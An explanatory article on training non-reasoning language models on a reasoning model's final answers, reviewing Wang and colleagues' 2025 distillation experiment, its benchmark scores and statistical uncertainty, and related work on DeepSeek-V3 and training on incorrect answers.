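# What a non-reasoning language model gains and loses when it is trained on a reasoning model's answers

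## What does it mean to train on a reasoning model's answers?

Training a language model on text that another language model wrote is usually called distillation. A teacher model answers a large set of prompts, and a student model trains on the prompt-response pairs until its responses resemble the teacher's.

The teacher here is a reasoning model, a language model that writes a long working-out, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. The student is a non-reasoning model, which answers directly, though its answer may include steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and other developers soon used its output as training data. One method discards the traces and trains the student only on the final answers. The student stays fast and cheap to run but learns from answers that the teacher worked out at length. Scores in maths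 and coding tend to rise after such training. The effects on instruction following and ordinary chat are harder to predict, and knowing exactly what text the student learns to reproduce helps explain why.

### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

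Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next, across an enormous body of text, gets a high probability. The result is a base model. DeepSeek's, for example, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, as the company reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A base model continues text, and that is all it does reliably. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, since plenty of documents contain lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of prompts with good responses, so that it treats a prompt as something to answer. (The line is blurrier than it sounds. DeepSeek noticed that its pre-training web pages included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so even its base model had probably picked up something from another company's instruction-tuned ones.)

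The standard tool for this further training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Each example consists of a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and training lowers the following loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y₍<t₎ for the response tokens before position t. The sum runs over the response tokens only, so in this form of SFT the model is given the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. A response token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the change in the model therefore comes from tokens to which it assigned a low probability.

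This sum doesn't measure whether the response is correct or whether anyone would like it. Training moves the student towards the teacher's wording, layout, length and mathematics together, and the digit that settles a calculation counts as much as the comma after it. What the student learns therefore depends mostly on the choice of response text.

### What a reasoning model writes

A reasoning model outputs a reasoning trace (T) followed by a final answer (A), with markers between them so that software can separate the two.

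DeepSeek's development of its models illustrates the split. A first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format, but not on how the model reasoned. During training, the reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

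R1-Zero's final answers contained only the result. DeepSeek wanted R1's answers to be readable, so it had another of its models turn traces into written solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that model was instructed to stay faithful to the trace, show the key steps, mark the result, and be concise. Even the sample solution for 5 + 4 has two steps before the boxed 9. The company then fine-tuned on a few thousand examples prepared along these lines before starting RL. In a later round of RL, a scoring model rated the helpfulness of only the final answer, not the trace.

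Training on a reasoning model's answers usually means training on short worked solutions, not just final results. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives a sample output of this kind. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model works through the divisions in its trace, then names the Euclidean algorithm in its answer and begins to explain it again for the reader. Answers leave out the search for a solution, including the false starts, second thoughts and most of the checking.

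### Three possible training targets

A developer who has T and A for a prompt can build three responses for the student to imitate. Answer-only training uses A. Summary-plus-answer training puts a short summary S of the trace before A. Trace training uses T followed by A. In *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, the best-known direct test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared answer-only and summary-plus-answer training but did not run trace training.

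This example is invented, and its token counts are rough. The prompt is: "A bakery packs muffins in boxes of 6 and boxes of 10. On Saturday it sold 14 boxes, holding 104 muffins in all. How many boxes of 10 did it sell?"

The trace T, about 200 tokens:

> Okay, 14 boxes, some with 6 muffins and some with 10, and 104 muffins altogether. I need the number of tens. Try half and half: 7 × 6 = 42 and 7 × 10 = 70, which makes 112. Too many, so fewer tens. Let me do it properly. Say t boxes of ten, so 14 − t boxes of six. Then 10t + 6(14 − t) = 104. That's 10t + 84 − 6t = 104, so 16t... no, 10t − 6t is 4t. 4t = 20, t = 5. Check: 5 × 10 = 50, 9 × 6 = 54, total 104. Good. And the question wants boxes of ten, not six, so 5.

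The summary S, about 30 tokens:

> Let t be the number of boxes of ten, write one equation for the total number of muffins, solve it, and check the result against the total.

The final answer A, about 75 tokens:

> Let t be the number of boxes of 10. The other 14 − t boxes hold 6 muffins each, so 10t + 6(14 − t) = 104. This simplifies to 4t + 84 = 104, which gives t = 5. The bakery sold 5 boxes of 10.

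| Training | Response the student learns to reproduce | Rough length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only | A | 75 tokens |
| Summary-plus-answer | S, then A | 105 tokens |
| Trace | T, then A | 275 tokens |

The loss has one term per response token, so nearly three quarters of the terms in the trace version come from the trace. The share is usually larger with real data, because real traces are much longer than this one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that reasoning made up over 90% of the text in maths and science transcripts. Trace training therefore mostly teaches the student to write traces, and it becomes a reasoning model because it writes them afterwards.

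A less visible difference is that the teacher wrote A with T in its context, whereas an answer-only student has to predict the same A from the prompt alone. This hardly matters in the muffin problem, because A includes every necessary step. On a hard problem, A may open with a substitution that the teacher found only after many failed attempts, and the student has to predict that substitution without seeing those attempts.

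### Why anyone would drop the trace

One reason to train on answers alone is that reasoning traces make a model slower and more expensive every time someone uses it. *GPQA Diamond*, by the testing company Vals AI, reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of science questions with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, the model scored 85.86% and used about 10,500 tokens and two minutes nineteen seconds per question. Without it, the model scored 79.55% and used about 2,000 tokens and under fourteen seconds. Six more points are worth five times the tokens and ten times the wait for a difficult proof, but not for a customer-service line. A developer who serves millions of short requests would like some of those six points without the wait, and answer-only training is an attempt to get them.

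The other reason is that the trace may not be available. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a response may involve a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for them as output but does not reveal them, and offers only a summary on request. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic likewise has no setting that returns the raw trace. Its optional summaries come from a different model, and several of its recent models may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the visible response.

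With teachers like these, trace training in the strict sense is impossible, because a student can train only on A, or at most on S and A. DeepSeek-R1's traces are open, so researchers who leave them out do so by choice. Wang and colleagues had R1's full traces and used a small separate model to write their summaries.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on what such training does comes from nine benchmarks. Their scoring methods differ greatly, so a change in style can affect scores on some benchmarks but not others.

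Five of the benchmarks mark a response right or wrong by its result. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. The model completes a function from its description, and the score is the share of functions that pass a set of unit tests. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 primary-school word problems, and a script compares the final number with the correct one. MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics and checks the final expression in the same way. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Vals AI describes them as questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right, and its script extracts the letter the model chose. MMLU is also multiple choice, with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from law to astronomy, and it tests knowledge more than long reasoning.

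IFEval measures instruction following with 541 prompts that contain constraints a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Under the strict prompt-level score, a response counts only if it meets every constraint in its prompt.

The three chat benchmarks rely on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's open-ended responses. AlignBench has 683 questions in Chinese, from writing to professional knowledge, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. MT-Bench uses the same scale on 80 two-turn conversations in English. AlpacaEval has 805 single instructions. Its judge compares each response with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. Version 2.0 corrects for length, since judges tend to prefer longer responses.

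A small difference in scores is less informative on a benchmark with fewer questions. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is roughly √(s(1−s)/n). That is 2.8 percentage points for a score of 85% on HumanEval, 3.6 for 50% on GPQA-Diamond, and under half a point on MMLU. A two-point gain on HumanEval means that about three more functions pass, which could easily be luck.

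The strongest models of 2026 score close to the maximum on several of these tests. In September 2026, Vals AI listed a top score of 95.45% on GPQA-Diamond (189 of 198 questions), and it has stopped running new models on the test. It has also retired MATH-500, where the top score was 96.40% (Vals AI, *MATH 500*). Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer include MMLU or MATH-500 scores, though developers can have other reasons for omitting a score. Leading models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K in 2024.

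*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how saturated a benchmark is. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best models divided by the standard error of that gap, so a value near 1 means the leaders are indistinguishable. The paper gives HumanEval as a typical saturated test, and MATH-500, whose top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, gets 0.92. However, the index replaces the number of questions with its square root, which inflates the standard error. With all 500 problems counted, the same formula gives MATH-500 only about 0.14. Still, a model at 99.2% has missed only four problems, so there is very little left to measure by any definition of saturation.

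Scores from different testers are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on its high reasoning setting, while Vals AI lists it at 96.00%. That gap is as large as many of the training effects in this field, so only comparisons within a single study are very useful.

It is harder to tell how close IFEval and the chat benchmarks are to their ceilings. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval and 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which left some room for improvement on both. The ceiling is not obvious when a judge model gives marks out of ten.

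The students in these experiments are much weaker than the 2026 leaders. On the Vals AI table, GPT-4o scores 53.79% on GPQA-Diamond, the first DeepSeek-V3 54.55%, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 50%. A non-reasoning student at that level can still gain or lose a lot on GPQA-Diamond. GSM8K is less informative, because a student that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points.

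## What did the direct experiment find, and how far can it be trusted?

In their April 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same student several times, changing only the answers. Their table only partly supports the result as people often summarise it, "better at maths and code, worse at instructions and chat". The student trained on the reasoning model's answers did better at maths and code than the one trained on the older answers that came with the prompts, but mostly not better than the one trained on answers from a strong non-reasoning model. Instruction following dropped after summary-plus-answer training but not after answer-only training. Whether chat got worse depends on which two versions of the student one compares.

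### Four students and one set of prompts

The team collected about 1.3 million prompts from open datasets, covering mathematics, code, science, general questions, instruction following, tool use and more. It then put together four sets of responses:

- Community answers, which came with the datasets.
- R1 answers, meaning DeepSeek-R1's final answers.
- Summary-plus-answer responses, also based on R1's output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the summaries.
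- V3 answers, from the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which is DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. These served as a control.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy on each set for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64 examples, or roughly 61,000 updates per student. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 8 × 10⁻⁶. The team did no preference tuning or RL afterwards, so the students should differ only because of the text they imitated and chance.

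Wang and colleagues tested the students on seven of the nine benchmarks described above, leaving out MATH-500 and AlpacaEval. The only maths questions were therefore primary-school word problems. On GPQA-Diamond, each student answered every question eight times with some randomness, and the score is the average. On the other benchmarks, it answered each question once, always taking the most probable token. GPT-4 judged the answers on both chat benchmarks.

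### The scores

AlignBench and MT-Bench scores are marks out of ten, and the rest are percentages.

| Benchmark | Community answers | R1 answers | Summary plus answer | V3 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| MMLU | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| IFEval (strict) | 73.4 | 76.9 | 61.2 | 76.6 |
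| AlignBench | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

The student scores higher on five of the seven benchmarks when trained on R1's answers instead of community answers. It gains 10.4 points on HumanEval, which is 17 more functions out of 164, and 8.5 points on GSM8K, which is about 112 more problems out of 1,319. It also gains 6.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, 3.5 on IFEval and 0.7 on AlignBench. MMLU is unchanged, and MT-Bench falls by 0.1. This comparison suggests that a developer with an old set of prompts and answers would benefit from replacing the answers with R1's.

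R1 answers look much less impressive when compared with V3 answers. The two students tie on HumanEval. The student trained on R1 answers is 2.0 points ahead on GSM8K, 0.3 ahead on IFEval and 12.4 ahead on MMLU, though the MMLU lead probably has little to do with knowledge. It is 7.6 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, 0.7 behind on AlignBench and 0.6 behind on MT-Bench. V3 answers beat community answers by 10.4 points on HumanEval, 6.5 on GSM8K and 13.6 on GPQA-Diamond. So a good recent teacher that doesn't reason before answering produced the same coding gain over community answers as R1, three quarters of R1's GSM8K gain and more than double its science gain.

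Summary-plus-answer training raised GPQA-Diamond to 47.7, which is 13.4 points above community answers and 7.4 above R1 answers alone. Both chat scores were also slightly higher than with R1 answers alone. But IFEval fell to 61.2, which is 12.2 points, or 66 of 541 prompts, below the student trained on community answers. This is the only large instruction-following loss in the table, and the "worse at instructions" part of the popular summary comes from it. Answer-only training has the highest IFEval score of the four, at 76.9%.

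### Where the paper's text departs from its table

Some of the confusion about this experiment comes from the paper itself. Wang and colleagues write that R1 answers led to marginally lower scores than the baseline, which they define as the community-answer student, on both AlignBench and MT-Bench. But AlignBench rose from 6.2 to 6.9. MT-Bench did fall, from 7.7 to 7.6, though because scores are rounded to one decimal, the real gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2. The R1-answer student did score lower than the V3-answer student on both benchmarks, so they may have meant that comparison, or the sentence may describe an earlier version of the table. They attribute the drop to the terseness of R1's answers. Terseness could still explain the gap between the R1-answer and V3-answer students, but the AlignBench score didn't drop against the baseline.

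The paper's conclusion also wrongly credits the summary method with "excelling in specific areas like instruction following". The summary student has by far the worst score in the table on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and the same sentence of the conclusion cites that result as an example of a trade-off.

Wang and colleagues also write that the summary student got the highest GPQA score among their models, at 47.7, but the V3-answer student got 47.9. Their statement is true only if the V3-answer student isn't one of their models, and they sometimes call it "external" or "externally sourced". Yet they describe generating the V3 responses themselves, as a control group, and the student's name has the same AM-32B prefix as the others. This matters a little, because if another group had trained that student, possibly with different settings, it would be a poor control. More likely,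 the team trained it and "external" refers to the teacher.

Where the text and the table disagree, arithmetic gives some reason to believe the table. A HumanEval score must be a whole number of functions divided by 164, and only about one in six percentages with one decimal place fits. Every HumanEval score in the table does, corresponding to 132, 141 and 149 functions, so these look like real test results rather than typos. One IFEval score fails the same check. With 541 prompts, 414 successes give 76.5% and 415 give 76.7%, so no whole number gives the 76.6% listed for the student trained on V3 answers. It may be a typo, or one prompt may have gone missing. The error is too small to affect any conclusion, but the same student also has the odd MMLU score.

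### How much could be luck?

Wang and colleagues call several of these differences significant but report no standard errors. A reader can estimate them from the sizes of the benchmarks. The idea is that the 164 HumanEval functions are a sample of all the functions someone could have written for such a test, and a different 164 would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. If two students get shares p₁ and p₂ of n questions right, the standard error of the difference is

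$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the HumanEval gain from R1 answers, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.909 \times 0.091}{164} + \frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{164}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The gain of 10.4 points is 2.7 times as large. Luck alone produces a ratio above 2 in either direction about one time in twenty, and above 2.7 less than one time in a hundred. The same calculation for the other main differences gives:

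| Difference | Points | Standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, R1 answers minus community | +8.5 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| HumanEval, R1 answers minus community | +10.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, R1 answers minus community | +6.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| IFEval, R1 answers minus community | +3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| IFEval, summary plus answer minus community | −12.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, R1 answers minus V3 answers | +2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
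| GPQA-Diamond, R1 answers minus V3 answers | −7.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval, summary plus answer minus R1 answers | −4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The GPQA-Diamond figures need an extra step because each student answered every question eight times. Averaging those answers removes most of the luck in a single response, but doesn't reduce the luck in which questions the test contains. Miller shows that if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging K responses per question shrinks the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it would be with one response. For eight responses that is 42%, which lowers the standard error of the R1 gain from 4.9 points to 3.1. Real GPQA questions won't be spread so evenly, so the standard errors for this test are rougher than the others.

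By this measure, the GSM8K gain and the IFEval loss are far outside sampling error, and the HumanEval gain is very probably real too. The IFEval gain from R1 answers could easily be due to sampling error. The GPQA-Diamond differences fall in between. A ratio of 2.4 is not reliable evidence by itself, because a table with this many possible comparisons will contain a few such ratios by chance.

These standard errors are probably too large, because all the students answered the same questions. Students tend to find the same questions hard, so a test that happens to contain hard questions lowers both scores, and the difference between them varies less than the formula assumes. Calculating a tighter, paired standard error requires each student's result on each question, but Wang and colleagues published only the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), by Sida Wang, who was not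 part of that group, suggests a way to estimate it without those results. It compares more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and finds that, on many benchmarks, the paired variance of a difference is about the same as the ordinary variance of a single model's score. On HumanEval, for two models at around 50%, that cuts the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4.

If his rule of thumb holds here, most of the ratios in the table grow by a factor of about 1.4. The HumanEval gain becomes 3.8 standard errors and the IFEval loss about 6. The IFEval gain from R1 answers becomes 1.9, still just short of the usual threshold.

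The chat benchmarks need different treatment because a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 instead of marking them right or wrong, and the paper doesn't report how widely the scores vary. Even if the judge gave only 1s and 10s, the widest spread possible, the standard error of the AlignBench difference between R1 and community answers would be 0.24 with 683 questions, and the gain of 0.7 would be about three times that. With a more ordinary standard deviation of two marks, the gain would be more than six times the standard error. The AlignBench rise, which the paper's text describes as a fall, is therefore among the firmer results in the table. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the same two-mark standard deviation gives a standard error of about 0.3. That makes the 0.1 loss against community answers too small to distinguish from chance, and the 0.6 loss against V3 answers borderline.

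AlignBench is an imperfect measure of chat ability, though. *ChatGLM* (2024) lists mathematics and logic among the benchmark's eight categories, and the judge marks each response against a reference answer. A student could therefore score higher by improving at maths without getting better at conversation. *AlignBench* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, also warns that judges may favour longer responses, responses in a certain position, or their own writing. Wang and colleagues don't break the score down by category, so we can't tell which categories changed.

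### One training run per student

Sampling error covers only the choice of questions. The scores would also have changed if the team had retrained the same student on the same data with a different random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. The paper reports one run for each set of answers, so it gives no direct estimate of how much the scores vary between runs.

Other experiments give very different estimates of how much scores vary with the random seed. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 4 E2B on its own output with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.2 points on every benchmark, including GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much more noise. It had been comparing training recipes using single runs, but when it varied only the seed, scores moved roughly twice as much as the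 sampling error on its 1,000-question benchmark. Older tests can be just as unstable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds on the COPA reasoning task was 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83).

If training noise were 1.2 points for each of the four students here, the GSM8K gain would still be 4.0 standard errors, the IFEval loss 3.7 and the HumanEval gain 2.5, even in an unpaired comparison. If training noise were twice the sampling error, these figures would fall to about 3.0, 1.9 and 1.2, and only the GSM8K gain would be clearly distinguishable from noise.

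The table itself suggests that the noise is nearer the low end. Three of the students trained on quite different text but scored within 3.5 points of each other on IFEval (73.4, 76.6 and 76.9). Three scored within 2.0 points of each other on GSM8K. Such close agreement would be surprising if a change of seed could shift a score by five or six points, though three students aren't many to judge by. On HumanEval, the R1 and V3 students each wrote 149 functions that passed the tests, so the coding gain could be due to chance only if the community-answer student had a particularly bad run. That is possible, and every "gain over community answers" in the paper is measured against that one run.

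The single learning rate is a related weakness, because a rate that suits one set of responses may be too high or too low for another. In *Olmo 3*, the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe trying several learning rates for fine-tuning and choosing the best by benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues mention no such search.

### What differs between the sets of answers

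The IFEval scores of 73.4 and 61.2 come from two students trained separately from the same base model, so the gap between them doesn't show that a model lost a skill it once had. The paper gives the student as Qwen2.5-32B, the name of the base model, rather than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise lists this team, along with DeepSeek, as an exception among groups that mostly started from the Instruct models. Each student therefore learned how to respond to prompts from its own set of answers. The experiment can show that one set of answers teaches instruction following better than another, but not how much a finished chat model would forget if someone trained it on R1's answers, which many developers would like to know.

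Part of the R1 advantage may also come from discarding wrong answers, which would help with any teacher. Some of the R1 responses came from a dataset that the same team had released a month earlier. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered it. The team compared maths results with reference answers, ran code against test cases, and discarded responses that failed. For other prompts, it scored answers with a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) and a second language model, and dropped those with low scores. It also removed responses with a broken format or too much repetition. Wang and colleagues describe the community answers as unprocessed data. They don't report how much of the R1 set had been filtered this way.

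A second complication could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The same dataset supplied some of the prompts, and R1 wrote most of its original responses. Wang and colleagues define community answers as the responses that came with the source dataset, and they don't explain what they did when those responses were R1's. If R1's text ended up in the community set, the baseline is partly R1 too, and the true gap between R1 and older answers is larger than the table suggests.

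The team also gave R1 special instructions for some prompts. For code, they asked it to think step by step and put the final program in a marked Python block. The people and models who wrote the community answers got no such instruction. The HumanEval script has to find the student's program before running it, which is easier when the program is always in a neat block, so a little of the HumanEval gain could come from formatting rather than better code.

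### How good a control is DeepSeek-V3?

The V3 answers are the most valuable part of the design. Without them, readers might credit R1's reasoning with the whole improvement over community answers, when much of it may come from R1 being a newer and better teacher. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because DeepSeek had already used R1-derived data to train the V3 family. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1's training data for writing, factual questions and translation in turn reused parts of V3's fine-tuning set, and that V3 wrote the reasoning before the answer for some of these tasks.

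The tie on HumanEval is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that a reasoning teacher adds nothing to answer-only training in coding, or equally that V3 had already learned the useful skills from R1 and the student learned them from V3's answers. Settling this would require a teacher of similar quality that wasn't trained, directly or indirectly, on a reasoning model's outputs, and the experiment doesn't include one.

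The V3-answer student scored 70.1 on MMLU, while the other three students scored between 81.0 and 82.5. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the 12.4-point gap to the highest score is about 1,700 questions, or 25 standard errors, which is too large to be sampling error. It is also hard to believe that the student knew less. It had the same pre-training as the others, and it got the best score of the four on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which would be surprising if it had lost that much general knowledge.

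A mismatch between the student's style and the test is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues ran MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt and used a script to find the chosen letter in each response. If the V3-answer student often wrote its answer in a form that the script missed, it would have lost marks for questions it got right. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with a model called Rnj-1, which wrote code even in response to chat prompts, something their test framework didn't expect. They left it out of their comparisons because their scores for it were far below its developer's (64.8 against 75.7 on a coding benchmark, and 16.1 against 43.3 on the 2025 AIME). Wang and colleagues don't discuss the V3-answer student's score, and only its MMLU responses could confirm that something similar went wrong here.

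Until someone checks, it is sensible to ignore that one number, and therefore not to count R1's 12.4-point lead on MMLU as an advantage of R1 answers. If answer extraction failed for one student on one multiple-choice test, it may have failed to a lesser degree elsewhere. GPQA-Diamond is also multiple choice, and the differences between the students' scores on it are hard to predict from their other scores.

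### Compared with Alibaba's own models

The results so far don't show how well any of these students performs compared with models from outside the experiment. Alibaba's researchers also tuned the same base model, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for both the base model and the tuned version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues later retested the Instruct model with their own software, and comparing the two sets of scores gives some idea of how much the test set-up matters.

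| Benchmark | Base model, Alibaba's test | R1-answer student | Instruct model, Alibaba's test | Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues' test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 90.9 | 88.4 | – |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 92.2 | 95.9 | – |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 40.3 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | 83.3 | 82.5 | – | 84.6 |
| IFEval (strict) | – | 76.9 | 79.5 | 81.9 |
| MT-Bench | – | 7.6 | 9.20 | – |

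The R1-answer student beats Alibaba's Instruct model only on HumanEval, by 2.5 points, or four functions. It is 3.7 points behind on GSM8K, 2.6 points behind on IFEval and 1.6 marks behind on MT-Bench. On GPQA, it is 9.2 points behind using Alibaba's score for the Instruct model, but only 4.3 behind using the score from Ettinger and colleagues. Neither report specifies the Diamond subset for these results, so even that comparison is approximate. The Instruct model's two GPQA scores differ by 4.9 points, nearly as much as the 6.0 points that R1 answers gained over community answers. The MT-Bench comparison also calls for caution, because a different version of the judge can shift every model's marks.

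The models being compared also differed in their training. Alibaba used more than a million SFT examples, about the same number as Wang and colleagues, but kept only responses that all of its automatic scoring systems accepted. It wrote programs to check that instruction-following examples obeyed their instructions. It then did preference tuning on about 150,000 pairs of responses, followed by RL with a reward model that rated qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The students in the experiment had none of this, so one would expect them to be weaker at chat, whoever the teacher was. Still, a developer who fine-tunes the base model on R1's answers alone doesn't get a better all-round model than the one Alibaba was already giving away.

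Both students outscored the untuned base model on HumanEval, but neither did on GSM8K. On HumanEval, the base model scored 58.5%, the student trained on community answers 80.5%, and the student trained on R1 answers 90.9%. On GSM8K, the base model scored 92.9%, the community-answer student 83.7%, and the R1-answer student 92.2%. The 8.5-point gap between the students on GSM8K, statistically the safest result in the experiment, therefore arose mostly because training on community answers lowered the score.

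Alibaba gave the base model four worked examples in each GSM8K prompt, which helps a model that hasn't learned to answer questions, and the students may have had none. That could account for some of the 9.2-point gap between the base model and the community-answer student, but the 92.2 still isn't evidence of new mathematical ability. The GPQA scores follow a similar pattern. The base model scored 48.0% with five examples in the prompt, and the V3 and summary students scored almost the same, at 47.9% and 47.7%. The R1-answer student scored 40.3% and the community-answer student 34.3%. Compared with the base model, answer-only training on R1 shows a gain in only one of the three subjects, coding.

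## Why do maths and coding scores rise?

When Wang and colleagues replaced community answers with R1's, the student gained 10.4 points on HumanEval and 8.5 on GSM8K. Several things about the training text changed at once, and any of them could have raised the scores. R1's answers may be correct more often, so the student learns from fewer mistakes. They may also show more steps, and because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, a student that writes more steps computes more before it gives a result. Finally, R1's answers may show useful habits, such as substituting a result back into the problem to check it. In the muffin problem, a community answer might wrongly give 9 (the number of boxes of 6), show only "20 ÷ 4 = 5", or solve the problem fully without checking the result.

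These explanations lead to different predictions. If correctness is the cause, training on wrong answers should remove most of the gain. If extra steps are the cause, the student's responses should get longer, and its scores should rise most where its responses lengthen most. If habits are the cause, training on well-organised solutions should help even when their results are wrong, and deleting the habits from the training text should remove the benefit. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the responses were or how many were correct, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

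### How DeepSeek-V3 learned from R1

In its technical report on the first DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) describes using an internal version of R1, which it had not yet released, to produce training data for mathematics, competitive programming and logic puzzles. (Chat data had a separate source.) R1's responses were accurate, but the company decided against using them as they were because of overthinking, poor formatting and excessive length. It wanted R1's accuracy in responses as clear and short as ordinary ones, and it got them in three steps:

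1. DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain, to write training data for V3. It turned each problem into two SFT examples. One paired the problem with its original response. The other paired it with R1's response and added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, that asked for reflection and verification.
2. It then trained the expert with RL, sampling responses with a lot of randomness. After hundreds of RL steps, the expert had learned to combine R1's style with the ordinary one, even without the system prompt.
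3. Finally, it used rejection sampling, which means generating many candidate responses and keeping only the good ones. The experts wrote the candidates, and DeepSeek selected accurate, concise responses to fine-tune V3.

After SFT, the system prompt presumably switched the expert between two styles, so that it could write like R1 with the prompt and more conventionally without it. RL could then bring R1's habits into the conventional style wherever they raised the score. V3 therefore learned from responses in which the experts blended the two styles, not from R1's final answers with the traces cut off.

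DeepSeek tested this data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. It trained one version on short step-by-step solutions and another on the experts' responses. The coding test was the August to November 2024 portion of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | Score, short solutions | Score, experts' responses | Average length, short solutions | Average length, experts' responses |
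| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 tokens | 783 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 tokens | 1,510 tokens |

The coding gain can't be mostly due to length. The responses were only 9% longer, but the model solved a fifth more problems. In the same report, the released V2.5 scored 29.2 on these problems when it reasoned step by step before writing code and 28.4 when it didn't. That reasoning added only 0.8 points, so another 65 tokens are unlikely to have added 6.3. Length may still have contributed something, because the average could hide longer responses to hard problems and shorter ones to easy problems.

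In maths, the model solved 43 more of the 500 problems, a gain of about 3.4 standard errors, but its responses nearly doubled in length. The extra 741 tokens could be smaller steps, checks or second attempts, and some of the gain may come from the additional computation that longer responses allow. In either subject, the experiment can't separate the effect of correctness from that of habits, because the experts' responses probably differed from the short solutions in both.

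### Do the training answers need to be correct?

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers used for training need to be correct. They had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, answer 3,000 maths problems sixteen times each, then trained separate students on the 22,222 responses with the right result and the 25,778 with a wrong one. Averaged over several students and two training losses, training on wrong answers produced 94.7% of the gain that training on right answers did across five maths benchmarks. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 19.1% to 42.8% after training on right answers and to 43.2% after training on wrong ones. It also improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems for which it had seen only wrong answers.

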